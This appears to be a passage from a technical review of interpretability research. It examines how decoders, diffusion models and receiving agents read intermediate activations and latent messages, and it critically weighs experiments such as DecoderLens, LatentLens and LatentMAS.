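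Interventions are an imperfect standard too, because their results depend on which message replaces the original. Mazaheri repeated the patching with four random pairings of prompts on a second task, in which the model tracked objects as they changed places. Between 15 and 23 of 42 components had a significant effect on the lens reading in each pairing, but only 14 did in all four. Nearly all the unstable results came from individual heads, while the results for the whole stream were stable.

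## What does a decoder make of what its encoder sends?

In a model with a separate encoder and decoder, the decoder receives the encoder's message and produces text or images, so researchers can use it to read the message without writing a second prompt or training a verbaliser. They usually read earlier encoder layers this way too, by stopping the encoder early and giving the decoder the activations at that point. In normal operation only the next encoder layer reads those activations, so the decoder is a stand-in reader for every layer except the last.

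### DecoderLens

Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, introduced this method for transformers. Let $\mathrm{Enc}_i(w)$ be the encoder's activations after layer *i* for an input *w*, and let *f* be the normalisation that the model applies before the decoder. For an encoder with *n* layers,

$$\text{normal output} = \mathrm{Dec}\big(f(\mathrm{Enc}_n(w))\big), \qquad \text{DecoderLens}_i = \mathrm{Dec}\big(f(\mathrm{Enc}_i(w))\big).$$

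With no change to the weights, the decoder's cross-attention computes its keys and values from layer *i* instead of layer *n*, and the decoder then generates a complete answer as usual. The method might work because the encoder's layers all write to one residual stream.

Langedijk and colleagues asked three sizes of Flan-T5, a language model with 24 encoder layers, for the capitals of all 193 UN member states. With normally capitalised prompts, the decoder gave more correct answers from a middle encoder layer than from the last one at every model size. With lowercase prompts, it did best from the last layer. The researchers suspect that this is because the encoder first has to put together country names that the tokeniser has split into pieces. The tokeniser splits 188 of the lowercase names, compared with 87 of the capitalised ones. When the medium-sized model was asked about Colombia, its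 decoder repeated the question at layer 8 and gave the right answer at layer 12. At layer 16 it wrote that Colombians are very friendly, at layer 19 it wrote "Buenos Aires", and at the last layer it returned to "bogota".

One study concludes that Flan-T5 encodes geographical information better in its middle layers. But as with Patchscopes, the model reading the activations could have supplied the capital itself, so the result shows only that the decoder responds better to the middle layers.

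### How much comes from the decoder?

A smaller model makes it easier to separate the encoder's contribution from the decoder's. Langedijk and colleagues trained a network with six encoder layers to read a logical formula with up to five variables and write values that make it true, with the option of leaving out variables that don't matter. When the decoder read the output of intermediate encoder layers, nearly all its wrong answers were still in the correct format. It also listed variables and truth values in the correct order when given random noise. The format therefore comes from the decoder and isn't evidence about the encoder.

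To find out what the message contributes, we have to compare the decoder's answers with chance. Each of the five variables can be true, false or absent, and at least one must be present, which leaves $3^5 - 1 = 242$ well-formed answers. On average, 29% of these satisfy a given formula. The embedding and the first two layers scored below 29%, so their well-formed answers are no evidence that the decoder got anything useful from those activations. Layers 3 and 4 scored much higher.

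The errors at layer 3 are better evidence about the encoder than the formatting is, because they follow the formula's negations, which random noise wouldn't do. One formula requires exactly one of "not *d*" and "not *a*" to hold. From layer 3, the decoder made both *a* and *d* false, which makes both statements true, as if it could settle each negated variable separately. From layer 4, it correctly made *d* true. In formulas with two such parts, layer 3 led to this kind of answer for at least one part in 87% of cases.

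Decoders also produced fluent output with little connection to the input in translation and speech. In the translation model NLLB, one English sentence was about a man named Siminoff appearing on a shopping television channel in late 2017. When given the first encoder layer's output, the decoder produced grammatical French about taking a break in a conversation on television. Layer 4 gave a sentence about the channel being put up for sale, and layer 5 gave a nearly complete translation. The word "late" was not translated until layer 11. In the speech model Whisper, a recording about turning off gadgets produced no text from the first seven of 24 layers and long, irrelevant sentences from layers 12 and 13. The sentence from layer 15 was mostly right but had "not news" instead of "not in use", and the sentence from layer 21 was entirely correct.

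In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a larger Whisper model with 32 encoder layers. Given activations from between about layers 20 and 27, the decoder sometimes began with the right words and continued with unrelated ones. At layer 26, it transcribed a recording that began "Yes, I need repose" as "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". From layer 27, it often repeated itself, and at the worst point it did so on about 60% of the 400 recordings. Only the last two layers reliably gave normal transcriptions.

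They also tested Qwen2-Audio, which connects the same encoder, with its weights frozen, to a much larger language model. It transcribed the speech accurately from the encoder's last five layers. At layers 28 to 30, both decoders receive the same activations, but Whisper's often gets stuck in a loop. The loops must come from how Whisper's decoder responds to these activations, since the words can still be recovered from them. When the researchers used earlier layers, Qwen2-Audio produced the phrase "Kids are talking by the door" for 390 of the 400 recordings, whatever the language. The phrase may come from a collection of emotional speech in the training data. Someone who saw only one of these outputs could easily mistake it for an encoder error.

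Some errors that seem to come from the decoder start in the encoder. Glazer and colleagues made 700 recordings in which one word was unlikely in context, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper transcribed the expected word in 153 of them. They then replaced Whisper's activations with activations from white noise, one component at a time. Doing this in the encoder restored the spoken word in 130 of those cases, which suggests that the encoder's message already favours the likelier word. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each recording had many chances to be corrected, and replacing activations in the decoder also worked in 126 cases.

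### Drawing what a text encoder sends

Image generators use a text encoder to turn a prompt into vectors. A diffusion model then starts from random noise and removes it step by step, reading the text vectors through cross-attention each time. In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) gave the diffusion model the output of an earlier layer of the text encoder, after applying the encoder's final normalisation. Without the normalisation, the images were meaningless.

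They studied Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose text encoder was trained to match captions with images, and Deep Floyd, whose text encoder, T5, was trained on text alone. In Deep Floyd, the layer at which the images first matched the prompt depended on the prompt's complexity:

| Prompt | Layers where correct images emerged (of 24) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 4–16 | "A cow", by layer 8 |
| One object with a colour | 16–20 | "A yellow dolphin", at layer 16 |
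| Two objects with colours | 20–24 | "A pink snail and an orange donut", at layer 24 |

Before that point, the images often contained the right things in the wrong arrangement. For "A cake on a cloud", the image from layer 8 showed a cake decorated with a cloud, the image from layer 20 showed a cake with clouds for frosting, and only the image from the last layer showed the cake on the cloud. Toker and colleagues compare the early representations to a bag of concepts with no relations between them.

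Common animals such as kangaroos appeared as early as layer 8, while accurate images of uncommon ones, such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, came mostly from the top layers. Common animals were those whose Wikipedia pages had at least 1,500 visits a day, and uncommon ones were those with fewer than 800. For uncommon animals, Deep Floyd typically drew some animal first, then one of the right broad kind, and finally the right species. Stable Diffusion's first meaningful image was usually already close to the final animal. Toker and colleagues attribute such differences to the text encoders, but the two systems also have different diffusion models, so the images alone aren't enough to tell which part is responsible.

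The main results cover only prompts for which all the images from the last layer were correct. This guarantees that every curve ends at 100%, but it doesn't explain why some prompts get there sooner than others. Among failures on prompts with one coloured object or a simple spatial relation, about 80% had a correct image at some earlier layer. Some of these successes may be luck, since image generation is partly random and each prompt had several earlier layers. In other failures, no layer gave a correct image. For "A black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer, perhaps because "black bear" is a common phrase. The diffusion model has presumably also learned from many pictures of black bears, so the colour could come from that model rather than the encoder.

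Won, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment*, turned the early successes into a way to improve images. Their prompts contradict how a unique thing looks, as in "Glass Saturn". During the first denoising steps, until the layout settles, they add an early-layer message $c_h$ to the final one $c_f$:

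$$\tilde c = c_f + \lambda\, c_h, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1 .$$

They then had another model estimate the probability that each image showed what the prompt described. For landmarks made of unusual materials, this score rose from 0.525 to 0.716 in Stable Diffusion 3.0. Using the early message instead of the final one during those steps gave 0.630. But the score for the same category went from 0.516 to 0.514 in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and scores for ordinary prompts barely changed.

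Won and colleagues argue that the gain arises because the final embedding discards information. Later layers can't add information about the prompt, but this doesn't prove that the last layer has lost the word "glass". It may still encode the material, but too weakly to overcome the diffusion model's tendency to draw Saturn as it normally looks. The experiment does show that the diffusion model can use the early layer's content, which the images from Diffusion Lens only suggested.

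In some newer image generators, the decoder adds information to the message it receives. Padding tokens fill out prompts shorter than a fixed length, and Diffusion Lens passes these tokens on with the rest. *Padding Tone* (2025) found that in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, the padding positions carry meaningful information while the image forms, even when the text encoder put none there.

The approach also works on image encoders, though less well. Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Vision Transformers*, used an image generator that can start from an encoded picture. Its drawings began to resemble the input only around layer 30 of 48, and drawings of single attention heads' outputs were mostly unrelated to it. To isolate a head *x*, they exaggerated its difference from its output on a noise image, $x^*$, and held all later heads and feed-forward layers at their outputs for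 the noise image:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x^* + 100\,(x - x^*).$$

The factor of 100 pushes the activation far outside its normal range, so the drawings needed a separate check. The researchers pasted a flower onto photographs and removed the heads whose drawings showed a flower. This moved the encoder's output back towards its output for the original photograph, and did so more than removing random heads from the same layers. The test used only eight photographs, but it compared the readings with an intervention in the unmodified encoder, which DecoderLens and Diffusion Lens did not do.

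### From a vision encoder to a language model

A language model that accepts images receives the projector's output vectors, called visual tokens, in the same sequence as its word embeddings. The simplest training method keeps the vision encoder and the language model fixed and adjusts only the projector, so that the language model assigns a high probability to the right caption.

This goal does not require a visual token to resemble a word. Suppose the embedding of "dog" is a unit vector *e*, and *z* is a perpendicular unit vector in a direction that no part of the language model reads. If we ignore normalisation, $e + 3z$ has exactly the same effect as *e*, but their cosine similarity is only $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. An image patch may also show something that no single token names. For both reasons, searching the embedding table for the nearest word can fail even when the language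 model can use the message correctly.

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, compare visual tokens with words in context instead. They ran about three million short image descriptions through the receiving language model and stored its activations for the words at eight layers. For each visual token, the lens finds the five stored activations with the highest cosine similarity and returns their words with the descriptions they came from. For a patch of a church tower, for example, it returned "clocks" from "large tower with clocks". The lens doesn't generate text, so it avoids invented sentences.

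To measure how often this works, they trained projectors for nine combinations of three language models and three vision encoders. GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five words fitted the patch. Its verdict matched the majority of human annotators 84% of the time. The lens gave interpretable words for 60–85% of visual tokens at almost every layer, from the input onwards. The logit lens stayed below 25% in the early layers and reached 60–80% only near the end, and only in some models. Searching the embedding table gave 34–62% for the OLMo language model but under 20% for Qwen2. For four combinations, Krojer and colleagues also trained a tuned lens, with these averages over all layers:

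| Language model and vision encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 with DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2 with SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
| OLMo with CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |

Unlike LatentLens, the logit and tuned lenses are used to find the model's next word. In one image with written text, LatentLens gave "couch" for the visual token for "couch", while the logit lens gave "potato".

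The standard for an interpretable token is fairly lenient, since a word counted even if it was only loosely related to the patch or described something elsewhere in the image. A projector trained for just 100 steps still scored 12%, which is a rough guide to the chance rate. Retraining from a different random start left the share unchanged, but only about half of the five words for each patch stayed the same. In six publicly available models, the average ranged from 86% in one 7-billion-parameter model to about 33–35% in two models with over 30 billion.

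Even before the first layer, visual tokens were usually most similar to text activations from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. They also changed little. Their cosine similarity to their starting vectors often stayed above 0.8 through the middle of the network, while that of text tokens often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. Krojer and colleagues think the vision encoder and projector have already combined each patch with its surroundings, as the language model does for words in its early layers.

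Much of this resemblance seems to come from training on captioning. Training a projector only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image cut the share of interpretable tokens from 72% to 38%. None of its words matched those from the captioning projector, and the ones that still counted as interpretable were generic, such as "upper" and "background". So the message depends on what the receiver had to do with it during training, as well as on the image.

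### Does the language model use the visual tokens?

Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the content they read affects the model's answers. Other researchers have removed visual tokens to find out where the model's needed information is. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) replaced the tokens at an object's position with an average token and counted how many correct identifications became wrong. The replacement significantly impaired the model. The test needs care because a model can sometimes name an object from its surroundings even without any of the object's tokens.

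*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced image tokens right after the projector in three models. Replacing an object's tokens hurt performance far more than replacing the same number of random tokens, or tokens that a gradient-based method had ranked as most important, so the damage isn't just a result of removing part of the image. Replacing the object's tokens impaired the models' ability to locate the object more than their ability to name it. *CircuitProbe* (2025) found the same contrast between object tokens and control tokens in models that process video.

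In *Beyond Intermediate States*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) had the language model in LLaVA-NeXT describe a single visual token without the rest of the image. For a patch that showed a carrot, it answered "Carrot" with a probability of about 80%, even though the token received little attention when the model processed the whole image. For patches of blank white background, it answered "Cat" or "Tree" with a probability below 10%. The language model again supplied these answers itself, but here their low probability indicates that.

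When Yang and colleagues removed a single token from the full image, the output hardly changed. They had to remove blocks of nine neighbouring tokens to measure an effect on the whole image. Neighbouring patches often show the same object, such as a carrot, so a token can be easy to interpret and still be unnecessary.

Together, these results make it very likely that language models use the object information in visual tokens, but they don't show that a particular word from LatentLens describes what the model uses. To test that, one could replace a token that LatentLens describes as "clocks" with one from another image that it describes as "windows" and check whether the caption changes to match.

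Such a test could fail, because models can produce internal visual messages that they barely use. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) studied four systems that generate vectors as intermediate steps when answering questions about images. For every system and dataset, at least one way of replacing these vectors with uninformative ones kept accuracy within two percentage points of the original.

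### Early layers and a decoder trained on late ones

The language model was trained to receive visual tokens as input, but the decoder of a text or speech model never received the outputs of its encoder's early layers in training. Like the logit lens, the decoder can therefore miss information that these layers store along directions it wasn't trained to use. Langedijk and colleagues call this representational drift and consider it an important limitation of their method.

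In Glazer and colleagues' experiments on Whisper, the decoder mostly produced empty text or punctuation when given the output of encoder layers up to about 22. Yet simple probes of layers 18 to 21 could distinguish several categories of spoken words, such as fruits and clothing, well above chance. The encoder therefore had information about the words several layers before the decoder could transcribe them.

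This affects claims about when an encoder computes something. Toker and colleagues conclude that the encoder retrieves knowledge gradually, because rare animals emerge slowly across its layers. But the text encoder could have identified the dik-dik at layer 8 and only later written it along directions that the diffusion model reads. Training a small correction for each layer, as the tuned lens does, would help distinguish these explanations. If the corrected message from layer 8 produced a dik-dik on prompts held out of training, the information was already present at that layer.

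A correct reading is stronger evidence than a failed one, provided the decoder couldn't have supplied the content itself. Whisper's decoder could not have produced a whole sentence about gadgets on its own, so the encoder must have sent most of it by layer 15. Flan-T5's decoder could much more easily supply a capital city.

A decoder can make fewer errors with an earlier encoder layer than with the last one, even though it was trained on the last. Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2025), in *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically*, found this for five of the seven languages they transcribed with Whisper, all of which had little or no training data. When the decoder used the last layer to transcribe Javanese, it wrote many Indonesian words. Using layer 29 of 32 instead gave spellings closer to the actual sounds and lowered the share of wrong characters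 from 41.3% to 36.1%. The researchers had expected earlier layers to work better because the final layers represent meaning more strongly and may be more specialised to the languages in the training data.

Developers can also train the receiver on more than one layer. According to *GRAN-TED* (2025), image generators follow prompts better when they receive an average over all *N* layers of the text encoder, each normalised first:

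$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_i).$$

A diffusion model trained this way has received the content of early layers, so its drawings of them should be easier to trust. But it has only received that content mixed with the other layers, so a single layer would still be an unfamiliar message.

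## When a planner passes its internal state to an executor, does the content matter?

When one part of a system makes a plan and another carries it out, a researcher can decode the plan, predict what the second part should do, and test that prediction by changing the plan. The planner and the executor can be parts of one network or two separate models.

### Plans inside one network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a network that learned the game from rewards, with no built-in procedure for planning. The network keeps a vector for each square of the board and updates them several times before each move. The researchers trained linear probes to predict from a square's vector the direction from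 which the player will next step onto that square and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Across the board, these predictions form a map of the route ahead.

The researchers then designed levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' directions to the vectors so that the map showed the long route. The network often took the long route even though the short one remained visible on the board, which is evidence that the network acts on its stored plan instead of choosing every move from scratch.

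A language model can pass a plan from one token position to later ones. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line that ended in "grab it", internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they also inserted "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green". The words before the ending changed too, so they also depended on the plan.

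In both cases the receiver could adapt to the sender's format because they learned their task together. Models trained separately have no common format, so someone has to build a connection between them.

### A hand-off between two models

Most language models are autoregressive, which means that they write tokens from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes, in any order. This may suit planning, but the resulting text is often clumsy. Berrayana, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-DARM*, therefore let a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters plan the solution to a problem and pass its final hidden states to an autoregressive executor with 3 billion parameters. A small network $f_\theta$, the projector, converts the hidden states $h(q)$ for a question *q* into vectors that the executor can take as input alongside the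 question. Training adjusts the projector to minimise

$$-\log p_{\text{exec}}\big(a \mid f_\theta(h(q)),\, q\big),$$

where *a* is the correct answer. This rewards any vectors that make the correct answer more likely, whether or not they convey the plan.

The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Test | Executor alone | Plan as text | Plan as 64 vectors | Plan as 128 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART-1 (easiest mathematics) | 44.5 | 53.5 | 78.5 | 70.5 |
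| DART-5 (hardest mathematics) | 36.5 | 27.0 | 54.0 | 36.0 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 3.5 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 54.0 | 52.5 | 52.0 | 44.0 |

Berrayana and colleagues emphasise the rise from 27.0% to 36.0% on DART-5, but the executor scored 36.5% without any plan. With 64 vectors, the system outperformed the executor alone, but that gain could have come from the training. The researchers trained the projector on 35,000 questions with answers, all from the DART and ARC collections that supply most of the tests, and also trained small adapters inside the executor. The executor that worked alone had none of this training. The training data did not include the AIME questions, so the gain on AIME is harder to explain as practice on similar questions.

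Berrayana and colleagues tried to find out why the vectors helped by counting how many of the system's failures disappeared when an autoregressive model supplied the plan as text. They conclude that passing vectors reduced planning failures. But in their detailed results, the share of failures they attribute to the planner fell on three of nine tests and rose on six. They did not give the executor a plan for a different question, which would have tested whether the content matters while keeping the training the same.

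Some robots divide the work in a similar way. In 2025 the robotics company Figure described Helix, a system in which a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters processes camera images and an instruction, then passes a vector to a much smaller network that controls the robot's movements 200 times a second. The smaller network also receives camera images, so it needs the vector for the instruction but could work out much of the scene by itself. One could test this by swapping in the vector for a different instruction in the same scene, and then for the same instruction in a different scene. Figure's announcement describes demonstrations but no such swaps.

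### Agents that share a cache

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LatentMAS, which connects copies of one language model without any training. In its sequential version, a planner, a critic and a refiner work in turn, and a fourth agent writes the answer. The planner is prompted for a step-by-step plan without the final answer; *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) reproduces the prompts. Every agent also receives the question.

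The first three agents write no text. At each step, an agent takes its last hidden state *h* and feeds it back as its next input, after a fixed matrix has made it more like a token embedding:

$$e = h\,W_a, \qquad W_a \approx W_{\text{out}}^{+}\, W_{\text{in}} .$$

Here $W_{\text{in}}$ holds the model's input embeddings and $W_{\text{out}}^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of its unembedding. After a number of such steps, the agent passes its whole key-value cache to the next agent. Accuracy was usually best with 40 to 80 steps.

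On average, LatentMAS was 2.8% more accurate than the same sequence of agents exchanging text, and about four times as fast. Zou and colleagues also prove that passing on the cache loses no information, but the final agent could receive all of that information and still not use the plan.

Passing the cache can also lower scores. In *StateBridge*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested LatentMAS with OLMo3-7B. It averaged 55.1% over five tests, compared with 71.8% for a single agent. Their method, which sends only the last 64 hidden states of a written message, rotated to resemble token embeddings, averaged 76.7%.

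These accuracies don't show what information the receiver used from the message. Extra vectors might make a model more likely to answer in the required format, whatever they contain. The systems may also differ in other ways. With Qwen3-8B on the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K, Zou and colleagues report 81.1% for a single agent and 93.8% for LatentMAS. But in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) ran the final agent with its usual prompt and no cache, and it scored 93.0% on their selection of questions. Most of the apparent gain over a single agent may therefore come from the prompt or other settings.

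### Four messages to compare

To separate these explanations, one can vary only the message. The receiver gets the true message, no message, a mismatched message, or a message it has generated itself with the same amount of computation. If *U* is the accuracy in each condition, the total effect of the true message splits into two parts:

$$U_{\text{true}} - U_{\text{none}} = (U_{\text{mismatched}} - U_{\text{none}}) + (U_{\text{true}} - U_{\text{mismatched}}) .$$

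A message's effect combines the effect of receiving a well-formed message, even one about something else, with the effect of its content being right rather than wrong. Comparing the true message with the self-generated one shows whether a separate sender contributes anything.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, applied these comparisons to LatentMAS with two sizes of Qwen3. For the mismatched condition, they averaged over four messages of similar length from other questions in the same test. The effects, in percentage points, were:

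| Test and model | Total effect | Effect of a mismatched message | Effect of the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge (science), 4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics), 4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

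In the first row, the messages have little net effect because two larger effects nearly cancel. A mismatched message lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and the right content recovered 5.17 of them. The 95% confidence intervals for both effects exclude zero. For the larger model, the signs of both effects are reversed, but that estimate comes from only 60 questions.

Useful content doesn't have to come from another agent. On GSM8K, the 4B model did 2.00 points better with its own message than with the sender's, but the interval for this difference includes zero. On MATH-500, the 8B model did 10.00 points better with the sender's message than with its own. Together with the last row of the table, this implies that the model's own message was no better than silence, while a message about a different problem improved the score by 8 points. The reason is unclear. The 10-point difference is four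 questions out of 40 in a single run, so chance may have played a large part.

Zhang and Emu also measured how much a message changed the probabilities of the receiver's first word. Larger changes weren't reliably associated with better answers, so a message can pass Lowe and colleagues' test for positive listening without improving the receiver's answer.

### Facts that only the sender has

A receiver that can solve the problem alone may not use even a good message. Cheng and colleagues therefore made up facts that the final agent could get only from the cache. Each example had a list of four statements such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", with random strings in place of names. The earlier agents received the list, but the final agent received only the cache and a question about which of the four names goes with a given signal word, with options A to D.

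With the true cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache made from an irrelevant list, which couldn't be used to answer the question, it scored 23–25%, about what guessing would give. A mismatched cache, made from another example, lowered accuracy further, to about 11%, because the final agent often gave that example's answer. About 64% of its answers had the letter that was correct for the other example, compared with 21–23% when the cache came from an irrelevant list. The content of the cache therefore determined the answers. Results were similar for a version that presented the facts in short paragraphs and for four other models, although Mistral-Nemo-12B reached only 84–86% with the true cache.

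When the final agent also received the list as text, it answered every question correctly, even with the mismatched cache that had misled it before.

Cheng and colleagues then ran standard tests, where the final agent receives the full question. They used 500 questions and five runs per model and test. The average accuracies for the two smaller Qwen3 models, in per cent, were:

| Test and model | No cache | Cache of zeros | Mismatched cache | True cache |
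|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | 92.4 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 90.8 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 95.6 | 95.8 | 88.1 | 88.3 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 96.6 | 96.2 | 97.0 | 96.6 |
| MedQA (medicine), 8B | 64.2 | 60.5 | 74.8 | 75.2 |

Because failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that there is none, Cheng and colleagues used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference above a chosen size in either direction. They set this size at 2.8 points, the average gain over text that Zou and colleagues report. For all seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark, including two with the 14B model, the data ruled out a difference of more than 2.8 points between true and mismatched caches. For Mistral-Nemo-12B they found no advantage for the true cache, but the result was too uncertain to pass the equivalence test. Replacing the cache with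 random numbers of the same mean and spread reduced accuracy to below 2%, so the final agent wasn't ignoring what it received.

On MedQA, the true cache raised accuracy by 11.0 points over no cache, but a mismatched cache raised it by 10.6, which shows how misleading a comparison with no cache can be. Formatting may explain much of the gain. The scoring program found no valid answer in 554 of 2,500 outputs without a cache, compared with 34 with the true cache. If about half of those 520 extra answers were right, they would account for nearly the whole gain.

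Both studies suggest that the right content can help the 4B model a little on GSM8K, but they differ on how much. Zhang and Emu found a gain of 5.17 points. In Cheng and colleagues' larger experiment, the unrounded figures give a total effect of −1.60 points, which splits into −3.12 for a mismatched cache and +1.52 for the right content. Their statistical test also detected this small gain, and the larger samples suggest that it is under 2 points. For the 8B model, Zhang and Emu's estimate was negative, while the larger experiment found an average difference of exactly zero.

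The bound applies only to the tests they ran. One of Zou and colleagues' largest gains over text was 5.1 points on the programming test MBPP+, which has too few problems for this design.

### Three systems with the same private facts

Cheng and colleagues gave the same task with private facts to two other systems. KVComm passes on the cache from selected layers only, 11 of 36 in this case. C2C, short for cache-to-cache, uses a trained projector to convert one model's cache into a form that a different model can use. All three systems had Qwen3-8B as the receiver. The average accuracies were:

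| System | True cache | Mismatched cache | Cache from an irrelevant list | Cache of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11% | 24% | 2% |
| KVComm | 32% | 23% | 24% | 24% |
| C2C | 23% | 23% | 21% | 6% |

In all three runs, KVComm's receiver did better with the true cache than with any alternative, so KVComm conveyed some of the private facts. C2C conveyed none that the experiment could detect. Its receiver did much better with any real cache than with zeros, so someone who compared only those two conditions could easily conclude that C2C had conveyed the facts.

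Cheng and colleagues tested one released version of each of the three designs, so their results don't rank the designs in general. C2C's main published results use a much smaller receiver, and its developers report only a small gain on one benchmark for the pair of models tested here. The projector learned from ordinary text and had never processed lists of random strings, which might also explain its failure. This explanation is less likely because C2C again showed no detectable transfer when the facts came in paragraphs.

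### Wrong messages can be worse than none

A receiver can also learn to use messages. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, trained an executor to carry out household tasks in the text-based game ALFWorld. A planner writes a plan, and the executor receives the planner's final-layer hidden states for the plan instead of its words. One part of the training objective rewards the executor for responding differently to the true message *H* and a message $\tilde H$ from another task:

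$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} \mathrm{JS}\big(p(\cdot \mid C_t, H),\; p(\cdot \mid C_t, \tilde H)\big) .$$

Here *S* is the set of positions in the executor's output, $C_t$ is the text up to position *t*, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence JS is zero when the two predictions are the same. Other parts of the objective reward correct actions and keep the predictions close to those the model would make from the written plan. The executors completed the following shares of tasks:

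| Executor and tasks | True message | No message | Mismatched message | Executor trained without plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, seen | 70.5% | 62.1% | 61.4% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unseen | 65.4% | 62.2% | 61.9% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, seen | 70.7% | 63.6% | 65.0% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, unseen | 70.9% | 58.4% | 63.4% | 70.3% |

Du and colleagues conclude that the executor uses the plan's content, and the comparison with mismatched messages supports this. On unseen tasks, removing the message lowered the Llama executor's score by 12.5 points. However, an executor that had never received plans (last column) did almost as well as the one with the true message. Training had therefore made the executor depend on messages without making it much better at the tasks.

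For Qwen on unseen tasks, random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real messages gave 64.9%, almost the same as the true message, so the details of the plan can't have mattered much. The mean might still have indicated the kind of task, though. On seen tasks, the same random vectors gave 65.7%, nearly 5 points below the true message, which is better evidence that the content matters.

Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, studied a sender and a receiver that are both diffusion models. A trained encoder computes each message, four vectors of 128 numbers, from the sender's hidden state. The most realistic task uses QASC, a collection of science questions whose answers each follow from two facts. Each agent gets one of the facts among several distractors, and the receiver must choose from eight options. The receiver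 was right 72.6% of the time without messages, 80.8% with true messages and 46.8% with mismatched ones.

Gazzaev and colleagues attribute the 34.0-point difference between true and mismatched messages to content. Only 8.2 points of it are a benefit over silence, while the other 25.8 are harm from the wrong message. The harm is so large partly because training encouraged the encoder to preserve the answer option, and the researchers took each mismatched message from a question with a different answer. The receiver therefore got something close to a hint at a wrong option. The 34.0-point difference confirms that the receiver uses the content, but it overstates how much a correct message helps.

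A simpler task gave more direct evidence of what the message carries. The researchers divided a chain of facts between two agents and then changed one of the sender's facts. The receiver gave the answer that followed from the new fact in 72.9% of cases, the same as its accuracy with ordinary true messages.

### When the message arrives

Gazzaev and colleagues also changed when and how often the agents exchanged messages. In one task, the first agent is told which of ten codes to report, but only the second agent has the codes, and it isn't told which one is needed. The first must send a request, and the second must look up the code and send it back. With two exchanges, the first agent was always right. With a single exchange just before the answer, the second agent had no chance to act on the request, and the first was right only 10.8% of the time, about as often as with no message.

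On QASC, the opposite schedule worked better. One exchange just before the answer gave 87.8%, compared with 80.8% for four exchanges. Each agent can interpret its own fact without help, and Gazzaev and colleagues suggest that early messages disrupt this work because they convey unfinished conclusions. That is plausible, but the two schedules differed in both the number and the timing of messages. They don't report results for a single early exchange, which would help show which mattered.

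The requests in the code task also show that a message can be useful without containing the answer. The first message contains no code, but it is useful because it changes what the second agent computes, and so determines the content of the reply.

### What the sender can add

If a receiver answers a share *s* of the questions correctly by itself, messages can raise its accuracy by at most 1 − *s*. On GSM8K, this leaves Qwen3-8B room to gain about 7 points, while the task with private facts leaves room for about 75. This limit explains part of the contrast between Cheng and colleagues' two sets of results, but not the MedQA result. Without a cache, the final agent got more than a third of the medical questions wrong, so it had room to improve, yet the right content added only 0.4 points over a mismatched cache.

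The planner in that system is a copy of the final agent and receives the same question. It has no extra medical knowledge, so it probably tends to fail on the same questions. The content can help only if the sender has something the receiver lacks, such as a fact or the result of a long computation. The 6.67 points that Zhang and Emu found for the 4B model on MATH-500 may be an example of useful computation, although the interval runs from 0.42 to 12.50. By the same reasoning, the planner in *Latent-DARM* has a better chance of helping than a copy would, because it is larger than its executor and is a different kind of model.

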